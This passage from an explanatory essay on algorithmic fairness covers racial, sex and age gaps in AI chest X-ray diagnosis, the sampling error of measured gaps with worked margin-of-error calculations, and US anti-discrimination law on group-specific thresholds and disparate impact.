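The odds of having no finding are about 3.5 times higher for a Black woman under 40 than for a white woman over 40. If an image is equally informative for both, an accurate model that can detect age and race will more readily call the younger woman healthy. With one threshold for everyone, it will miss more illness in her group and raise fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had good grounds to rule out random error, but the pattern they found could still result from this difference in odds. They noticed that another measure, the share of ill people among those the models called healthy, tended to favour women and younger patients, and they attributed this to how common disease was in each group.

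Bernhardt and colleagues write that a gap can arise because groups differ in the kinds of patient they include, in their rates of disease, or in how often doctors miss the disease. Developers can correct for the first two differences by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. If doctors missed disease, the labels are wrong, and someone has to read the images again.

Wrong labels also undermine the test, because the researchers drew their test images at random from the same collections. A model that copied the doctors' oversights would seem to miss nothing, like the software that reproduced the managers' ratings. A perfect model would find the overlooked cases and so would seem to diagnose disease too often. The study found the opposite in most of the under-served groups. Different disease rates are a stronger rival explanation than wrong labels.

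The labels were also unreliable. Software had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its "no finding" labels in CheXpert scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might carry doctors' biases and that the disparities probably came from the data. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models are fair, and they did not show that patient differences fully account for the gaps.

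Later work has mostly repeated the finding rather than explained it. *Nature Medicine* published a second critical comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), and a reply to both. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model on MIMIC images. It found a difference of around 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, with the same trade-off between missed illness and false alarms. Disease rates are likely to differ most between these groups. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that patients under 40 make up only 6.3 per cent of the cases it used from PadChest, another public collection, so uneven data remain a problem. Radiologists could make progress by matching the groups for age and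 disease, then relabelling a sample of images from each.

Even then, the rates would describe a model's output, not what happens to patients. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that such statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with real outcomes. An overlooked X-ray does the most harm if a hospital uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first.

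### Gaps that come from small numbers

A gap can also be an accident of who happened to apply. Hardt and colleagues set this aside by assuming that the auditor knows the true rates, which is reasonable for a credit bureau with data on thousands of people. For smaller samples, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*]

where *p* and *q* are the two true positive rates, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of qualified people behind them. The original lender approved 48 of 60 in A and 15 of 30 in B:

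1.96 × √[0.8 × 0.2 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 30] = 0.21

The gap is 0.30, so the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.51. If the auditor repeated the exercise with many fresh sets of applicants, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the lender's long-run gap. This one excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether the gap is modest or very large.

If B had only eight qualified applicants and the lender approved four, the gap would still be 0.30, but the margin would be 0.36. The interval would then run from −0.06 to 0.66, so it's possible that the lender doesn't disadvantage B at all. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If B had three qualified applicants and the lender approved all of them, the formula would assign no uncertainty to B's rate of 1. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of 0.44 to 1 for that rate.

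True positive rates are calculated only from qualified people, so a group with many applicants but few qualified ones can still give a poor estimate. The group with fewer qualified people also limits how precisely the gap can be measured. With 30 qualified people in B and a million in A, the margin of error would still be 0.18. To measure a gap to within 5 percentage points when both rates are around 0.8, an auditor needs about 490 qualified people in each group.

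Fixed limits for an acceptable gap ignore sampling error. Suppose a lender's long-run true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups. In a sample of 60 qualified applicants from one group and 30 from the other, the measured gap would exceed 0.1 nearly a quarter of the time. An auditor who checks 40 combinations of race, sex and age can expect about two to look significantly different at the 5% level by chance.

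The X-ray study left out subgroups with 15 or fewer members, but even with 16 people, a measured rate of one half has a margin of error of 24 or 25 percentage points. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain the odd result for patients over 80, which they estimated from only 37 images. Their confidence intervals come from five models trained with different random seeds and tested on the same images, so the intervals show how much the training process varies but not how much the rates would change with different patients.

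### What US law allows

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, a neutral practice that harms one group more without adequate justification. A lender or employer who closes a gap by setting a separate threshold for each race is engaging in disparate treatment.

Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has explicitly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests, or otherwise adjusting the results, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on such grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes an exception for special credit programmes that serve disadvantaged groups, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop for-profit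 lenders from using race or sex to define who qualifies for them. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they have to estimate it, often from names and addresses, before they can measure a gap.

Hardt and colleagues' two lenders would therefore be in different legal positions. The lender that profiles can close its gap by no longer using the marker of group membership, but the lender that looks only at wealth would have to add race to its decisions, which the law forbids.

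Both could look for better information about everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the results by race. But it said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Hellman argued in 2020 that designers may sometimes go further and let an algorithm use race to decide which other traits to consider. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Her argument mainly concerns the Constitution, which binds governments. Private lenders and employers have to satisfy the statutes. The Supreme Court has also become more hostile to racial classifications since it struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

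Disparate impact claims usually start from selection rates, so a gap in true positive rates does not by itself establish disparate impact. The "four-fifths rule" also uses selection rates, and flags a group selected at less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The original lender approves 20 per cent of B and 64 per cent of A, a ratio of 0.31. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that even the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is job-related and necessary. A gap in true positive rates could matter at that stage, because it suggests that the test misses capable people in one group.

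In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Rejected applicants can therefore still sue employers themselves.

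The law is less certain for lenders. The credit statute does not mention disparate impact, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers such claims, and the Bureau proposed in 2025 to state that it does not. In 2015 the Court did recognise disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included a claim that its automated underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring.
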